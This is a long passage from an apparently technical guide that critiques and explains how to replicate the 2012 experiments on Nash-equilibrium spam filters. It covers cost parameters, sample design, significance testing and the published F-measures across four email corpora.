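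For any fixed ρ₊₁, the held-out emails gave a value of ρ₋₁ close to the best one for later mail. But ρ₊₁ had almost no effect on the held-out F-measure, even though both parameters mattered much more on later mail. The researchers concluded that they could not estimate ρ₊₁ well without labelled mail from the period when the filter would run, or other knowledge of the senders. They fixed ρ₊₁ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM on all four corpora, because these values generally did best on the held-out emails across many values of ρ₋₁.

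This is a reasonable way to choose a filter's setting but a poor way to measure a spammer's costs. A value of 8 did well because the resulting filter classified mail accurately, perhaps just because it regularised the weights by a useful amount. The experiment did not measure what rewriting costs anyone. The senders behind a provider's mail in 2007 are also unlikely to have had the same costs as those behind a spam trap in 1999.

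A tester should therefore run the simulation with several values of ρ₊₁ and report the filter's score for each. If the Nash model does better at every plausible value, the uncertainty about ρ₊₁ hardly matters, but if it does better only near 8, the result depends on a number that nobody has measured. The tester could also let the sender's costs vary at random. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) does this in its spam game and treats a Nash equilibrium as the special case where the learner is certain of those costs.

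#### Did the chosen values meet the bound?

The bound is sufficient but not necessary for a single equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues also tested values below it. They ran extragradient descent and the line search on the same samples of 400 emails, starting each from different random points, and measured how far apart the resulting filters were. They did this 10 times for each setting.

When the parameters met the bound, both algorithms always arrived at the same filter, within numerical accuracy. They still did when the product ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ was up to four times too small. At larger violations, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria. The text gives these violations as 8 and 16 times, but the legend of the accompanying plot gives them as 16 and 64 times. The agreement at smaller violations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique, because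 ten restarts can miss a second one.

With ρ₊₁ = 8, Nash logistic regression meets the bound only if ρ₋₁ is at least 0.125. With ρ₊₁ = 2, the Nash SVM needs a ρ₋₁ above 0.5. Brückner and colleagues do not report the ρ₋₁ values in their semi-artificial test, so readers cannot tell whether those values met the bound. Brückner says he tuned ρ₋₁ by cross-validation when he counted the sender's changes, which can easily select a value below the bound.

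The parameters in one experiment clearly violate the theorem's condition for a unique equilibrium. To show how the number of changes depends on ρ₊₁, the researchers fixed ρ₋₁ at 1/n, or 0.0025. The product of the two is 0.02 at ρ₊₁ = 8, which is 50 times too small, and at ρ₊₁ = 2 it is 200 times too small. Both violations are far larger than the fourfold violation in the convergence test, where all runs still agreed. The equilibria in this experiment may still be unique, but neither the theorem nor the convergence test supports assuming so.

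Anyone who repeats the semi-artificial test can easily settle the question by printing ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ after tuning. If the product is below 1, the next step is to restart the solver from different points and compare both the filters and the altered emails.

### Inspecting the sender's changes

Even a correctly computed equilibrium can include changes to emails that no spammer would make. As a first check, Brückner and colleagues measured how much the simulated sender added to and deleted from each email on average. The table gives additions first and deletions second.

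| Corpus | Spam, Nash logistic regression | Spam, Nash SVM | Legitimate mail, Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 22.5 / 31.2 | 17.9 / 23.8 | 0.7 / 1.0 |
| Mailinglist | 8.6 / 10.9 | 6.9 / 8.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Private | 24.3 / 11.2 | 15.6 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| TREC 2007 | 15.0 / 11.4 | 11.1 / 8.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The sender rewrites spam heavily and barely changes legitimate mail, although the game allows it to change both. The researchers consider this realistic because few legitimate senders write with spam filters in mind, except perhaps newsletter publishers. Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 game did not allow the sender to change legitimate mail.

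The amounts are harder to interpret. Brückner explains that they differ between corpora, despite the same ρ₊₁, because the tuned values of ρ₋₁ differ. In the best-response formula, the length of the shift is proportional to the length of w, so a learner who penalises large weights less faces a larger shift. A tester who retunes the filter's regularisation therefore also changes the attack, even if the sender's cost parameter stays the same.

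#### Fractions of words

The counts in the table are sums of fractional changes. The original word lists contain only ones and zeros, but the sender can change a 1 to 0.9 or a 0 to 0.1. A figure of 31.2 deletions could therefore mean that the sender removed 31 words entirely and reduced another by 0.2, or that it reduced 312 words by 0.1 each.

The simulated sender is more likely to make small changes to many words, because it shifts each email against the whole vector of weights, and this kind of filter gives some weight to most words in its sample. *CaFA* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for tabular data, describes the same pattern, in which attacks that minimise squared distance tend to alter many features.

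Because the sender shifts every email in the same direction, an email can end up with a negative value for a word it never contained. If "mortgage" has a positive weight, for example, the sender subtracts a little "mortgage" from every email, including those without the word. Nothing in the game prevents this, since the limits on the sender's moves are too loose to have any practical effect.

The published counts fit this account. In Nash logistic regression on the ESP corpus, the ratio of additions to deletions is 0.72 for spam and 0.70 for legitimate mail. On the Private corpus, the ratios are 2.2 and 2.0. Spam and legitimate mail use very different words, so the ratios would probably differ more if the sender deleted only words that were in the message. But the counts for legitimate mail are small and rounded, so this evidence is only suggestive.

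The 2009 game had a tighter rule, under which the sender could change each value in a spam email by at most half of its original amount. This prevented the sender from deleting absent words, but also from adding new ones, which is one of the most common tricks in real spam. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that letting the sender make fractional changes to yes-or-no features typically makes the filter too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter.

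A tester can check how much an attack depends on fractional changes by setting every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1, then scoring the filter again. If the attack only lowered the values of 312 words by a tenth each, rounding undoes all of it. If the filter still misses the spam, the sender's changes at least correspond to a list of whole words. The tester can then read that list to check that the changes would be useful to a spammer, which deleting the name of the advertised product would not be.

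### From altered vectors to emails that someone could send

A list of words must still be turned into an email. Brückner and colleagues describe this step as a "pre-image problem", the task of finding an input that has the required features. They note that it typically has several solutions and that the sender may choose any of them, because all cost both players the same. In the game, a readable advertisement and the same words in random order have identical costs, but a spammer would earn money only from the advertisement. The semi-artificial test avoids the problem because its filters score the altered vectors directly, so no one has to write the emails.

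Research on malware has examined this gap more closely. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes attacks on the numbers a classifier receives from attacks on the real object. It calls the difficulty of turning altered numbers back into a real object the inverse feature-mapping problem. The numbers do not generally determine one, so an attacker has to search among possible objects and accept only realistic ones.

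According to *CaFA*, no general solution exists because each field needs its own rules about which changes are possible. For email, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews two ways of turning computed changes into text. One approximates the target values of TF-IDF, a measure of how characteristic a word is of a message, and the other inserts selected words into the original email. Insertion suits spam because a sender can add a paragraph of harmless words without changing the advertisement. Deletion is harder, but on the ESP and Mailinglist corpora the equilibrium sender deletes more than it adds.

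Other researchers have changed the limits on the sender to keep its moves closer to the original message. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), the altered text must stay similar to the original in a representation that places words with related meanings close together. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" then counts as a small change, which is an improvement on treating all words alike. However, the limit still applies to a vector, and a vector close to that of a good advertisement may not belong to any advertisement.

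The gap does not necessarily make the results wrong. *PAD* (2023), a study of malware detection, points to earlier attacks that evaded scanners even though the researchers could only approximately convert the altered vectors into files. In its preliminary experiments on Android malware, the unintended side effects of the conversion did not noticeably weaken the attack. Whether the same holds for spam would have to be tested, and the side effects may well be more damaging to an attack that makes hundreds of tiny changes than to one that changes a few features completely.

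*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that scores malware detectors in two tracks. In one, the attacker changes up to 100 features directly, while in the other it must produce real Android apps with at most 100 altered features. To qualify for either track, a detector must flag no more than 1% of harmless apps, so it cannot win by blocking everything.

A spam tester could do the same on a small scale. The tester would insert the words that the equilibrium sender adds most into the original messages, remove the words it reduces most, and run the edited messages through the whole filter, including the step that splits text into words. A person could then check whether the messages still advertise anything. The difference between the filter's score on these messages and its score on the altered vectors shows how much of the attack still works in text that someone could send.

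A simulated sender can edit real messages without computing an attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports a test on text-message spam in which the researchers substituted characters, inserted spaces and appended a short harmless phrase. Anyone could send the edited messages, but the researchers chose the edits in advance and did not optimise them against the classifier. A filter that withstands those edits may still fail against a sender who looks for its weak points, as the equilibrium sender does.

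## Giving the filter and the sender separate samples

In each trial, Brückner and colleagues solved two games, each on a different sample, and tested the filter from one against the altered emails from the other. The solver returns a filter and a set of altered emails together, so a tester could also run it once and score the filter on those emails.

### The protocol

1. Set aside the oldest emails in the corpus as the training portion.
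2. Draw 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from it at random. These are the learner's sample.
3. Train the ordinary classifier w on the learner's sample, and compute the Nash model ẇ from the same 400 emails.
4. Draw a distinct 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the same training portion. These are the sender's sample, D.
5. Compute the equilibrium of the game built on D, and keep the sender's move, Ḋ.
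6. Score w and ẇ on D and on Ḋ, which gives four F-measures.
7. Carry out steps 2 to 6 100 times for each corpus and average the F-measures.

The game in step 5 also produces a filter, v, which the test does not use. The sender expects to face v but actually faces ẇ.

Brückner and colleagues leave out two details that a replicator needs. They do not give the size of the training portion for this experiment, though they used the 2,000 oldest emails to tune the regularisation parameters and the 4,000 oldest to count the sender's changes. They also do not say whether "distinct" samples have no emails in common or are separate draws that could overlap. If 30% of a 4,000-email portion is legitimate, two independent draws of 200 from those 1,200 emails will share about 33. With a 2,000-email portion, they will share about 67, a third of the sender's legitimate mail. It is safer to draw the sender's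 sample from the emails left after the learner's draw.

### Why the samples must differ

The learner's cost function adds up a filter's losses on altered emails, and ẇ is the filter that minimises it, so those emails are training data. Brückner and colleagues warn that they "must not be mistaken for test data", which arise only after both players have committed to their moves. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the game to players who randomise, and also assumes that the test distribution is unavailable during training.

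Write L for the learner's sample and L̇ for its altered version in the learner's own game. If w and ẇ have the same regularisation parameter ρ₋₁, then

θ₋₁(w, L) ≤ θ₋₁(ẇ, L) and θ₋₁(ẇ, L̇) ≤ θ₋₁(w, L̇),

because w is by definition the cheapest filter on L and ẇ the cheapest on L̇. Measured by the learner's cost, the ordinary classifier can't lose against a passive sender on a shared sample, and the Nash model can't lose against an active one. A Nash model that was useless on new mail would still show this pattern. The F-measure counts errors instead of adding up smooth losses, so it can break the pattern, but it will usually follow it.

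An invented example shows how misleading a shared sample can be. Each sample has five spam and five legitimate emails, the filter may block on two words, and the sender's only trick is to delete "pills" from its spam. In the learner's sample, all five spam emails contain "pills", three also contain "offer", and the other two happen to contain "Thursday". The legitimate emails contain none of these words. An ordinary learner blocks on "pills" and "offer", the two most common spam words. A learner that anticipates the trick blocks on "offer" and "Thursday".

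The sender's sample is similar, except that "Thursday" occurs in two of the legitimate emails and in none of the spam. After the sender deletes "pills", the filters have these F-measures:

| Filter blocks on | Learner's sample, altered | Sender's sample, altered |
|---|---|---|
| "pills" and "offer" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "offer" and "Thursday" | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Anticipating the sender seems to solve the problem on the shared sample, but the word "Thursday" had nothing to do with spam. On the separate sample, both filters catch three of the five spam emails, and the filter meant to be more robust also blocks two legitimate messages.

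Separate samples are also more realistic, since a spammer does not have the mail a provider used to train its filter. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) lists five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the filter's parameters, and its verdicts on trial messages. The sender in the semi-artificial test knows only the features and the algorithm. It still has an easier task than most spammers, because it gets 200 legitimate emails from the same source as the provider's.

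### Two games instead of one

Because the samples are separate, the pair (ẇ, Ḋ) is not an exact equilibrium of either game. In the sender's game, the best filter against Ḋ is v, not ẇ. In the learner's game, the sender alters the emails in L, so Ḋ is not a possible move.

Using separate samples also violates one of the conditions under which equilibrium play is rational, that both players fully know both empirical cost functions. Each function is a sum over one player's emails, which the other player hasn't seen. The players share an underlying game whose costs are averages over all the mail that could arrive. Nobody can compute those averages, so each player approximates them with 400 emails.

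The best-response formula from the previous section shows how this weakens the attack. The sender shifts each email against v, by (1/ρ₊₁)σ(vᵀẋᵢ)v. It expects the spam score to fall by σ(vᵀẋᵢ)‖v‖²/ρ₊₁, but the score that the real filter assigns falls by only

σ(vᵀẋᵢ) · ẇᵀv / ρ₊₁.

If the two weight vectors are equally long, the actual fall in the score is the expected fall times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With a cosine of 0.7, a sender who expects to lower a score by 1.60 lowers it by 1.12. The rest of the effort goes into words that looked important only in the sender's sample. The same formula holds for the ordinary classifier, with w in place of ẇ.

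Larger samples should bring v and ẇ closer together. A word that occurs in 10% of spam will appear in about 20 of 200 spam emails, with a standard deviation of 4.2, or 21% of the expected count. With 800 spam emails, the standard deviation falls to 11% of the expected count. The frequencies of rare words converge more slowly, and a word in 1% of spam has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. The uniqueness theorem applies to one sample at a time, so it doesn't show how fast the equilibria of two samples converge.

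A tester can measure the gap by computing the cosine between v and ẇ at several sample sizes. It is best to enlarge only the sender's sample at first, because enlarging the learner's sample also improves the ordinary classifier, and a change in the scores could come from either effect.

None of this works if the underlying game has several equilibria. Suppose legitimate senders could mark their mail as genuine with either "invoice" or "receipt", and the filter could learn to trust either word. Both conventions are stable, but if the filter trusts "invoice" while the senders write "receipt", it blocks their mail and both sides are worse off. A shared-sample test would never reveal this mismatch, because one run of the solver returns both halves of the same equilibrium. With separate samples, the learner may compute its half of one equilibrium and the sender its half of the other, and larger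 samples will not fix the mismatch. Ẇ could then score badly on Ḋ even though it would be a good filter against the matching sender.

So the uniqueness bound has to hold in both games. If the cost factors are equal and both games use the same ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁, the bound is the same for both samples and at every sample size. Tuning ρ₋₁ separately on each sample gives the sender a wrong idea of how heavily the learner regularises. The tester should instead tune it once, on the learner's sample, and use that value in both games.

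### Emails from one campaign in both samples

Random sampling can keep each email out of more than one sample, but emails from the same campaign can still end up in both. A campaign that accounts for 1% of the spam has about a 75% chance of appearing in both samples. When it does, the test includes near-copies of the filter's training emails, much as it would with a shared sample.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, describes a related effect for a classifier that gives each item the label of the most similar training item. If a random split puts all of a small cluster of one class on one side, the classifier gets every item in the cluster wrong when tested on that side. If the split divides the cluster evenly, each test item from the cluster has a close neighbour with the right label, and the error rate falls.

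Shared campaigns help both filters on D, but they probably help the Nash model more on Ḋ. The learner's game alters its copies of the template in roughly the same direction as the sender's game alters the test copies. The Nash model has therefore trained on emails close to the altered test emails, while the ordinary classifier has trained only on unaltered copies.

To check for this, a tester can match each email in D to the most similar email in the learner's sample, then score the emails that have close matches separately from the rest. If the Nash model's lead comes mostly from the emails with close matches, the samples share too many campaigns. The tester can fix this by grouping the spam before sampling, for instance by shared links or long identical passages, and assigning each group to only one player. Newsletters need the same grouping, especially in the Private corpus.

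Grouping messages by campaign may be too strict for some purposes. If a spammer rewords a campaign halfway through, the provider's training mail already contains copies of the old version. A random split is closer to that situation, while a grouped split is closer to a campaign the provider has never seen. Running both requires little more than computing time.

### Both samples from the same months

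Both samples come from the oldest mail, so the protocol tests the filter against the sender's alterations but not against changes in mail over time. This is deliberate, and it makes the difference between D and Ḋ easy to interpret. As a result, though, even the scores on Ḋ may be higher than the same filter would get on ordinary mail a year later.

A tester can check for drift by scoring w and ẇ on an unaltered sample from a later block of the corpus. If they do much worse there than on D, the mail has drifted. The tester can then compute the sender's equilibrium move on the later sample too, and score the filters on old and later mail, each with and without alterations. This shows how much drift and the sender's alterations each harm the filters' performance, and whether together they do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

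Real spammers had already adapted the mail in the later samples to the filters then in use, and the simulated sender adds its own changes to theirs. A filter's score on this altered mail therefore reflects two rounds of adaptation, and the tester controls only the simulated one.

### A hundred repetitions from one small pool

Brückner and colleagues marked differences between w and ẇ as significant at the 5% level but did not name the test. The choice of test matters because their repetitions reuse the same emails. With 1,200 legitimate emails in the training portion and 400 in each repetition, the average legitimate email appears in 33 of the 100 repetitions. If the portion were half that size, it would appear in 67.

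A plain paired t-test treats the 100 differences as independent, so more repetitions shrink the standard error towards zero even though they add no information about mail outside the pool. Dietterich demonstrated the problem with two simulated classifiers that had the same overall error rate but made their mistakes on different halves of the population. When a sample happened to contain slightly too many items from one half, one classifier looked better, and repeated random splits of that sample made the difference statistically significant. The more splits he used, the more often the test found a difference that did not exist. He concluded that nobody should use this test.

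Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed corrections that take the choice of training sets into account. In the best-known one, the variance of the average difference is not s²/J but

(1/J + n_test/n_train) · s²,

where J is the number of repetitions, s² is the variance of the differences between them, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With 100 repetitions and 400 emails on each side, the factor in front of s² rises from 0.01 to 1.01, so the standard error becomes ten times as large. Suppose the Nash model leads by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.030. The plain test gives t = 3.3, which looks decisive, while the corrected test gives t = 0.33.

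The correction is probably too severe here. It was designed for experiments that repeatedly divide one fixed dataset, whereas each repetition of this protocol draws 800 emails from a few thousand. The right answer lies between the two tests, but it may be impossible to find exactly. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that cross-validation, a closely related method, has no universally unbiased estimator of its variance. But in simulations reported in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, the corrected tests did not find too many spurious differences and could still detect real ones.

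With a large corpus, a tester can avoid most of the problem by never using an email twice. According to Biggio and colleagues, TREC 2007 has 25,220 legitimate emails, which is enough for 63 repetitions without overlap. The corpus also covers a short period, so drawing from all of it mixes little old mail with new. The repetitions will still contain spam from the same campaigns unless the tester first groups the spam by campaign.

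For smaller pools, Dietterich recommends the 5×2cv test if it is practical to train each method ten times. The test splits the data into random halves five times, each time training on one half and testing on the other, then swapping them. This suits the semi-artificial test because each half can serve once as the learner's sample and once as the sender's. In *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Alpaydin (1998) found that the result could depend on factors that should not affect it. He proposed a version that combines several statistics, which gave fewer false positives in simulations. Both tests were developed for error rates on unaltered data, so a tester should first try them on two filters known to be equally good.

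A tester can check whether any test's standard errors are believable by repeating the experiment on a second pool of the same size, such as the next 4,000 emails. If the average lead changes by many times its standard error, either the mail has drifted or the repetitions were less informative than they seemed. Drift is the less likely explanation for a corpus that covers as short a period as TREC 2007.

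### Two sets of coordinates

The solver works with coordinates instead of words. Brückner and colleagues built a new feature map, the rule that turns words into coordinates, from each sample, so the learner and the sender have different maps. The seventh coordinate in one map doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other, which means the learner's filter can't directly score the altered emails that the solver produces for the sender.

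With the linear kernel that Brückner and colleagues used, there is an exact way to translate. Every altered email is a weighted mixture of the original emails in the sender's sample, and the filter's weight vector is a weighted mixture of those in the learner's sample. In his thesis, Brückner writes the game in terms of such mixtures. If an altered email has the mixture weights bⱼ and the filter has the mixture weights αᵢ, its score is

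Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ bⱼ k(lᵢ, xⱼ),

where lᵢ is an email in the learner's sample, xⱼ is one in the sender's, and k counts the distinct words that the two have in common. The tester only needs a 400-by-400 table of these counts.

Alternatively, the tester can build one map from all 800 emails and use it for both games. The learner's map then depends on the sender's mail, but with a linear kernel the filter doesn't change. The learner's equilibrium weights are always a mixture of the emails in its own sample, so any word that occurs only in the sender's sample gets a weight of zero. With a nonlinear kernel, this argument no longer holds, and the tester may have to reconstruct the altered emails first.

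An error in this step is easy to mistake for a very effective attack. If the tester scores D correctly from its words but feeds the solver's raw coordinates for Ḋ into the filter, the scores on Ḋ drop to roughly chance level. To catch the error, the tester can set ρ₊₁ so high that the sender changes almost nothing. The scores on D and Ḋ should then be nearly identical.

### A separate sample for the test emails

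Biggio and colleagues provide a more general recipe for building training and test sets under attack. It starts with an ordinary split into training and test data and asks the tester to specify how the attack affects each. The tester then builds a test set one email at a time:

1. Choose at random whether the email is spam or legitimate, using the proportions expected in operation.
2. Choose at random whether the attacker has altered it, using a probability that may differ between the two classes.
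3. Draw an email from the corresponding set, such as altered spam, and put it back so that it can be drawn again.

In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails of TREC 2007 in order of arrival, trained the filter on the first 10,000 and tested it on the next 10,000. They selected the words the filter could use from the training emails alone. The attacker altered every spam email in the test set and no legitimate ones, and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each. Biggio and colleagues repeated the test with increasing limits to see how quickly the filter's performance declined.

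Their attacker knows the filter's exact weights, so it changes the words with the largest weights first and needs no sample of its own. The equilibrium sender must infer the weights from D, which is also the test set. A larger D therefore makes the scores more precise but also gives the sender a better estimate of the weights, and a tester may want to vary these two effects separately.

A third sample would separate them. The sender would still compute v from its own sample. It would then use the best-response formula to alter test emails that neither player had seen. The tester could give the sender 100, 400 or 1,600 emails to learn from and score the filters on the same test emails each time. The test set could also be much larger than 400, because altering an email once v is known takes a single short calculation, while solving the game for thousands of emails would be slow.

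Drawing emails with replacement, as Biggio and colleagues do, can't make up for a small test set. They point out that an attack that alters each spam email in a fixed way produces at most as many different emails as there were originals. A test set of 10,000 emails drawn from 200 altered spam messages repeats each message many times, and a tester who treats the copies as independent will again overstate the precision of the scores.

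## Running the four-way comparison and reading the scores

Each repetition of the protocol ends with two filters and two versions of the sender's sample. Testing each filter on each version gives four scores, which measure different things.

| | Ordinary classifier, w | Nash model, ẇ |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sender, D | How good is a filter with no precautions if nobody adapts? | What do the precautions cost if nobody adapts? |
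| Equilibrium sender, Ḋ | How much harm does an adapting sender do to a filter with no precautions? | How much do the precautions help if the sender adapts as predicted? |

Each column shows how much one filter's score drops when the sender changes, and each row shows which filter does better against one sender. A provider chooses the filter but not the sender, so the rows matter more. A poor filter can also show no drop down its column. For example, one that flagged every email would score 0.667 against any sender.

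### The scores from 2012

Brückner and colleagues report these F-measures, averaged over 100 repetitions for each corpus:

| Corpus | Pair | w on D | ẇ on D | w on Ḋ | ẇ on Ḋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | Logistic | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailinglist | Logistic | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | Logistic | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
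| ESP | SVM | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailinglist | SVM | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private | SVM | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | SVM | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On the ESP corpus, which holds the email provider's mail, logistic regression's score fell from 0.957 to 0.912 when the sender moved. Nash logistic regression held steady, scoring 0.924 before the move and 0.925 after, but it started 0.033 lower.

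The Nash model's score fell in six of the eight rows, and Nash logistic regression lost 0.032 on the Private corpus. Using the Nash model against the equilibrium sender would have spared a provider part of the ordinary classifier's drop, from 14% of it for the SVM pair on Private to 62% for the logistic pair on Mailinglist.

In every row, the learner did worse when both players made their equilibrium moves than when neither did. The same was true in the invented game with the payoff table.

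The differences are easier to judge as counts of emails. Suppose logistic regression blocks 10 of the 200 legitimate emails in an ESP sample, whether or not the sender moves. This number should hardly vary, because the equilibrium sender barely changes legitimate mail. An F-measure of 0.957 then means the filter misses about 7 of the 200 spam emails, and 0.912 means it misses about 24. If Nash logistic regression also blocks 10 legitimate emails, it misses 19 or 20 spam emails against either sender.

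The scores on the altered mail (Ḋ) do not show whether the SVM withstands attacks better than logistic regression, because the two faced different senders. The ordinary SVM scored 0.928 on the altered ESP mail and logistic regression scored 0.912, but the sender in the SVM game changes fewer words. The comparison is fair on unaltered mail, where the Nash SVM beat Nash logistic regression on all four corpora.

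Brückner and colleagues say that the Nash models significantly outperformed the ordinary classifiers against the equilibrium sender on all four corpora. Against the passive sender, who leaves mail unaltered, they say only that the ordinary classifiers were "generally best". The exception is TREC 2007, where the Nash SVM was ahead by 0.002. The repetitions reuse emails from a small pool, so the significance test probably overstates how certain all these differences are.

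#### Has anyone replicated them?

These results date from 2012, and the mail was already old. No one appears to have published a replication. Brückner's thesis and the preprint by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer report the same averages, but both describe the same experiment.

The closest thing to a repetition is an independent group's experiment in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. The researchers drew two separate samples of 500 emails from Spambase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails, and computed an equilibrium on each. They then tested the filter from one equilibrium on the altered emails from the other, and repeated this for ten random splits. They adapted the setup from *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up by a team that included Brückner and Scheffer.

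However, both players in that experiment had squared losses, the sender's costs varied at random, and the researchers measured prediction error instead of the F-measure. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 2012 scores. Rota Bulò and colleagues also built on the 2012 game, but their sender gains whenever the filter is wrong, even when it blocks legitimate mail, so it differs from a sender who wants all mail to arrive.

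### How likely must the equilibrium sender be?

The Nash model costs something if the sender is passive and pays off if the sender plays the equilibrium, so the choice depends on how likely each sender is. Let a be the F-measure that the Nash model gives up against the passive sender, b its gain against the equilibrium sender, and p the probability of meeting the equilibrium sender. The Nash model's expected advantage is

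pb − (1 − p)a,

which is positive if p is greater than a/(a + b).

On the ESP corpus, the logistic pair has a = 0.033 and b = 0.013, so the threshold is 0.033/0.046, or about 72%. At that probability, both filters have an expected F-measure of about 0.925. Brückner and colleagues did not calculate such thresholds. The ones below follow from their published averages, and the last column shows how much each could change because those averages are rounded to three decimal places.

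| Corpus | Pair | a | b | Threshold | Range due to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | Logistic | 0.033 | 0.013 | 72% | 70–74% |
| Mailinglist | Logistic | 0.003 | 0.018 | 14% | 10–19% |
| Private | Logistic | 0.017 | 0.009 | 65% | 62–69% |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic | 0.001 | 0.006 | 14% | 0–29% |
| ESP | SVM | 0.016 | 0.011 | 59% | 56–63% |
| Mailinglist | SVM | 0.002 | 0.015 | 12% | 6–18% |
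| Private | SVM | 0.004 | 0.004 | 50% | 38–63% |
| TREC 2007 | SVM | −0.002 | 0.008 | None | None |

On Mailinglist and TREC 2007, Nash logistic regression is worth using if the chance of meeting the equilibrium sender is more than about one in seven. On ESP, it is worth using only if the equilibrium sender is more than about two and a half times as likely as the passive one. The Nash SVM is worth using on TREC 2007 however likely each sender is, because it did better against both.

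Besides the uncertainty from rounding, the averages vary with the choice of emails, and Brückner and colleagues give no standard errors for them. For the logistic pair on TREC 2007, a is only 0.001, so a slightly different pool of emails could easily change its sign.

The probability p applies to whole test runs, in which the mail is either all unaltered or all optimised by the sender, so it is not the share of spam messages that come from adapting senders. An F-measure is a ratio, so its value on a mixture of messages differs from the average of its values on each group. If a filter blocks 10 of 200 legitimate emails in each of two runs, and catches 190 of 200 spam emails in one and 170 in the other, its scores are 0.950 and 0.895, which average 0.922. On an even mixture it would catch 180 and score 0.923. This small difference can matter because some values of a are also tiny.

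The thresholds also assume that these two senders are the only possibilities. The ESP corpus has the highest thresholds in the table, yet Brückner and colleagues note that the Nash models did especially well on it in the chronological test. Real mail had changed over the years in ways that neither D nor Ḋ represents, so a provider that relied on the 72% figure could have rejected the filter that later did better.

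#### Choosing without a probability

Few providers could estimate p, but they can compare regrets. A filter's regret is the difference between its score and the best score available against the sender it faces. For the logistic pair on ESP, the Nash model's largest regret is 0.033, when the sender is passive, and logistic regression's is 0.013, when the sender plays the equilibrium.

The table of thresholds usually contains both models' largest regrets, which are *a* for the Nash model and *b* for the ordinary classifier. The exception is again the SVM pair on TREC 2007, where the Nash model has no regret and the ordinary SVM's largest regret is 0.008. A provider that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose the ordinary classifier in both ESP rows and for the logistic pair on Private, and the Nash model in all the Mailinglist and TREC rows. The SVM pair on Private is a tie.

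A provider that cares about its worst score would instead prefer the Nash model, whose lower score is higher than the ordinary classifier's lower score in all eight rows. On ESP, Nash logistic regression scores at least 0.924 against these two senders, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. Whether that higher minimum justifies giving up 0.033 against a passive sender depends on how much a bad month harms the provider, which the F-measure does not measure.

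### The attack was not aimed at the ordinary classifier

The sender computed Ḋ as its best response to v, the Nash filter from its own game, and never optimised its emails against w. The score of w on Ḋ therefore doesn't show how the ordinary classifier would perform against an attack optimised for it. Because v resembles the Nash model ẇ more than it resembles w, the attack in the bottom row is aimed at a filter much like the Nash model but different in kind from the ordinary classifier.

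A sender who targeted the ordinary classifier would usually do more damage, because one who targets the Nash model wastes some effort whenever w and v point in different directions. If the ordinary classifier also has larger weights than the Nash model, a sender who targets it gains more from each change and so makes bigger changes.

The best-response formula given earlier shows how much this can matter. In an invented example, ‖w‖²/ρ₊₁ is 4, ‖v‖²/ρ₊₁ is 2 and the cosine of the angle between w and v is 0.7. A spam email scores 1.8 under both filters. If the sender responds to v, its score under w falls to 0.55, and the ordinary classifier still blocks it. If the sender responds to w, that score falls to −0.10 and the email gets through.

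The published score of 0.912 for logistic regression on ESP is therefore probably too optimistic as a forecast for a provider whose ordinary filter spammers have studied. For that provider, b would be larger and the threshold lower. A tester can check this by adding a third row to the comparison, in which the sender responds to w. This row requires only one short calculation per email and no equilibrium solver, but it models a sender who knows the filter, so it supplements the equilibrium row rather than replacing it.

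The best response to w minimises the sender's own cost, so it is not the worst possible attack. A sender with lower transformation costs, or one who simply wanted to do harm, would mount a more damaging attack.

### The sender has the costs that the Nash model assumes

Although the direction of the attack favours the ordinary classifier, the choice of the sender's costs favours the Nash model. The learner's game and the sender's game use the same loss functions, the same transformation cost (squared distance) and the same ρ₊₁ (8 for the logistic pair and 2 for the SVM pair). The Nash model is therefore trained against a sender with exactly the costs used in the test, while the ordinary classifier is trained without any information about the sender.

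So the test is partly circular. A win in the bottom row shows that a Nash model's precautions still work on a different sample of emails, and when scored by actual errors instead of smooth losses. It doesn't show whether real spammers have these costs.

Brückner and colleagues made the problem worse by choosing values of ρ₊₁ that suited the Nash models on held-out mail and then giving the simulated sender the same values.

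Running the simulation with several values of ρ₊₁, as recommended earlier, partly removes the circularity, but only if the tester varies the sender's value and keeps the filter's fixed. The Nash model could keep its value of 8 while the sender uses 2, 4, 16 and 32. The sender's changes would then range from much larger than those the filter was trained for to much smaller.

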